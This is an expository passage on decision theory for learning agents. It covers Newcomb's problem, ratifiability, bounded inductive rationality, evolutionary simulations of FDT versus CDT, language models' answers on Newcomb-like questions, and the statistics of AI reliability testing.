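two-boxing: 5(1 − p) + 15p = 5 + 10p.

The machine one-boxes a fraction *p* of the time, so overall it averages

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

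| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Whatever the machine's policy, its track record shows that two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. Each increase in two-boxing lowers its overall average, and it ends up with 5 a round when it could have had 10. This happens even though the machine follows its record correctly, because the record compares actions under the current policy and doesn't show what a different policy would have yielded.

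### When learners settle down and when they don't

Philosophers call a decision *ratifiable* if the chosen act still looks best once you have decided on it. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a learner settles on must be ratifiable, provided that the learner keeps trying every action, its estimates of each action's reward become accurate, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate more and more reliably. In their Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to two-box every time. A learner that stops experimenting early may do better. If it happens to one-box from the start and never tries two-boxing, it earns 10 a round and its estimates give it no reason to switch.

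A ratifiable policy exists in every problem where the rewards change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts your policy, waits in one of the two cities. You get 10 if you avoid him and 0 if you don't. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average. A simple learner that nearly always takes whichever action looks better can't settle on this policy, because it never mixes the two actions evenly. It mostly chooses Damascus until Death is usually there, then switches to Aleppo, and later switches back.

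Other learners choose better-looking actions more often and gradually become less random. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if its randomness decreased slowly enough. They also constructed a three-action problem in which the same kind of learner will almost certainly never settle on a policy. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose all three actions equally often, and whenever the learner gets close to it, it learns from experience to move away again.

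Bell and colleagues introduce these problems, which sound contrived, with an example about self-driving cars. Suppose a company randomly chooses whether its cars drive carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, and the careful days bring far fewer accidents for slightly longer journeys. The company therefore makes all its cars careful. Once other drivers realise that these cars always give way, they cut them off, so journeys take much longer and some of the safety gain is lost. Choosing the days at random normally makes such a comparison fair, but here it also kept other drivers from knowing how the cars would behave, so the test couldn't show how they would respond once they knew.

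One way to avoid the problem is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. A learner that one-boxed for a month and then two-boxed for a month would average 10 in the first month and 5 in the second. Bell and colleagues mention research on learners of this type but leave open how practical they are. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up their result with a different kind of agent, which considers a set of possible environments and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. So far this agent handles only small problems, and preparing for the worst case is a normative commitment that other agents may reject.

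### Testing hypotheses by acting on them

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from what we can reasonably require of a learner with limited computing power. Suppose a machine must choose between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. Standard theory assumes that agents know all of mathematics, so it offers no guidance except to calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. Taking the 0.6 seems to be the sensible choice.

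Their theory concerns an agent who faces one decision after another, with rewards between 0 and 1. It also uses a list of *hypotheses*, each with a recommended option and a promised reward for every round.

1. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward she will get.
2. In the long run, her estimates must not be higher on average than her actual rewards.
3. If a hypothesis promises more than she estimates, she counts as *rejecting* it in that round.
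4. She tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. Its record is the total reward from its tests minus the total it promised.
5. If she rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, its record must fall without limit.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor shows how the conditions work together. If all winnings are divided by $1,001,000 to keep them between 0 and 1, one-boxing earns about 0.999 and two-boxing about 0.001. An agent who always two-boxes and estimates 0.001 satisfies the second condition. But the hypothesis "take one box and get 0.999" always proves correct, so its record never falls. By the fifth condition she can reject it only finitely many times, so her estimates must eventually stay at 0.999 or above. Her rewards must match her estimates on average, and only one-boxing earns that much, so in the long run she one-boxes almost every time.

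The hypothesis "take both boxes and get 1" promises even more. She may keep rejecting it forever only if she also keeps testing it, and each test lowers its record by about 0.999.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can meet these conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the choice, and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much soon run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even a discredited one eventually gets another chance. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list receives 1/n in round *n*. Between the thousandth round and the millionth, this adds up to about 6.9, enough for the two-boxing hypothesis to buy about seven more tests.

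This agent one-boxes, while Bell and colleagues' learner two-boxes, because the predictors differ in what they can foresee. In the auction example the predictor foresees even the agent's tests, so whenever she tries two-boxing she finds the opaque box empty. In Bell and colleagues' version the tests are random and the predictor can't foresee them, so a learner that usually one-boxes and occasionally tries two-boxing will usually find the box full.

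### Why not minimise regret?

The algorithms that learn from several rules aim for low regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case in which this is the wrong aim. A machine can take 0.5 for certain or accept an offer that pays 1 if the machine's program takes the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. A machine that accepts the offer therefore always gets nothing.

A machine that always takes the 0.5 earns as much as possible. But its regret is 0.5 a round, because the offer would have paid 1 in every round if we hold fixed what it was worth. A machine that alternates between the two earns only 0.25 a round. Its regret is 0.25, because always taking the 0.5 would have earned 0.5 a round, and so would always accepting the offer, again holding fixed what it was worth in each round. Judged by regret, the alternating machine is better, even though it earns half as much.

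Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by using only rewards that the agent actually receives. Their theory is therefore attractive if we want to judge a procedure by its results, but its guarantees are weak in other ways. Like Reichenbach's guarantee for the straight rule, they hold only in the limit. The agent also considers only the reward from the present decision and ignores that decision's effects on later ones. And the fifth condition can require the agent to test a bad hypothesis repeatedly, which is unacceptable if one test could be fatal.

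The theory also does not determine what happens when two such agents meet. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, they can learn either to cooperate or to defect nearly every time, whereas regret-minimising learners can't learn to cooperate that often. Oesterheld and colleagues prove only that each agent will average at least 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting.

### A simulated contest between theories

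One way to compare decision theories is to let their followers compete and see who wins. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) does this with computer simulations. In one of them, 10,000 agents met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 4 each, and a lone defector got 10 while the other player got 1. A third of the agents always defected, which is what CDT recommends, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before playing, each agent saw a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. After every 100 games, higher earners were more likely to be copied and lower earners were more likely to be removed.

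FDT's followers cooperated when the signal identified the other player as a follower of FDT, and otherwise defected. At the start, their average payoff per game was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators. They later took over the population. They also took over when Topper chose the payoffs at random, and when nine in ten agents were defectors at the start. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and had no advantage.

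The signals largely determine this result. They report which theory an agent follows, and nobody can fake them. Suppose a few agents always defected but sent FDT's signal. When such an agent met a follower of FDT, it would average

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4,

while two real followers of FDT average 6.7 against each other. The impostors would multiply until the signal was no longer worth trusting. The simulation also comes close to breaking Greene's rule that rewards must not depend on which theory an agent holds, because players treat each other according to their labels.

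Topper's second contest used Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. An agent who would leave the smaller prize when both boxes are full averages

0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910,

and one who would take both averages 1,100. FDT's followers quickly took over. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, they did so in only three of the first six runs. If the predictor is weak or the prizes are similar, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, so the two theories earn the same.

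Topper hoped such contests would help settle what it means to be rational. But a two-boxer can predict these results without running the program, and she will object, as usual, that the comparison lets the forecast change with the agent's theory.

In the last contest, everyone guessed a number from 0 to 100 and tried to come closest to two thirds of the average. Topper had CDT's followers ignore one another's guesses. With equal numbers of random guessers and followers of each theory, CDT's followers guessed 23.68, while FDT's guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. Topper concedes that this treatment of CDT may be shallow. CDT lets its followers estimate what everyone else will guess, so the contest mostly shows how much less accurate a guess is when it leaves out a third of the players.

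### Asking language models

Language models learn mainly from text, and we can test what they have learned about decision theory by asking them questions. Epoch AI describes DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems from a team at Redwood Research. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. The 407 *capability* questions have correct answers that followers of any decision theory should accept, while the 130 *attitude* questions test what the model itself favours.

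*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses questions of this kind to measure how similarly two models reason. One attitude question is whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. In a capability question, Alice is about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and could buy a sleep mask. Someone who would take both boxes after seeing inside them, but only one if she couldn't see, has a good reason to wear the mask. Two models that answered at random would agree on about 34% of the questions.

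According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models were more likely to one-box if they did well on capability questions, and also if they scored well on general tests. The paper also found that the models it questioned in early 2026 one-boxed and recommended smoking in the smoking lesion case. FDT supports both answers, but so do some versions of EDT. When asked directly which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*.

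The better reasoners favour one-boxing, but this is not straightforward expert testimony for it, because nobody assigned opinions to these models at random. They may have read many of the same online essays, in which FDT is popular, and some may have learned from the output of others. A hundred identical answers from one model should also count as something closer to one opinion than to a hundred.

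The same post shows how easily training can change such opinions. Its experiment used reinforcement learning to train the language model Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. Afterwards, in a test with 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. Bell and colleagues' theorem suggests why such training would favour defection. When two players follow the same policy but draw their actions separately, the policy is ratifiable only if neither player could gain by departing from it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, only defection meets that condition. More surprisingly, practice in one game also affected Kimi's answers to an abstract question. The change is not evidence for CDT, since nobody gave Kimi a new argument.

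Some attitude questions don't measure attitudes very well either. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of another Claude model, gives the example of an AI assistant that notices a program will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily think no warning is necessary.

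Even a perfect score would show only that a model can reason about these problems when someone sets them out clearly. A model that explains why twins should cooperate may not notice that the program it is negotiating with is a copy of itself.

### From occasional success to reliability

We could instead give AI systems real tasks and count how often they succeed. We usually need a much higher success rate than the one that makes a system look impressive. A system that makes the right decision 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 100 independent decisions without a mistake.

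The longer a task takes, the more chances a system has to fail. Suppose a system completes half of the tasks that take an hour, and is equally likely to go wrong in every minute. To succeed 80% of the time, it must be limited to tasks of about 19 minutes. For 99% the limit is about 52 seconds, and for 99.9% about five seconds. Real systems may not fail at a constant rate, but an engineer who hears that a system "can do" hour-long tasks should ask how often it completes them.

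High reliability also takes many tests to establish. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so 300 straight successes are reasonable evidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time. To get equally good evidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, we would need about 30,000 successes in a row.

When results depend heavily on luck, even a long test may be too short. If an AI trading system beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, it would take 100 years of results for the average gain to be twice its standard error.

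All these calculations assume that the tests resemble the decisions the system will face later. An AI system's success can change those later decisions. Suppose a company tests one copy of a program against strangers, likes the results, and sells a million copies. Many of the program's opponents are now copies of it, and others have studied how it behaves. More tests against strangers would make the estimate of its performance against strangers more precise, but they wouldn't measure how well it does against opponents who reason as it does or can predict it.
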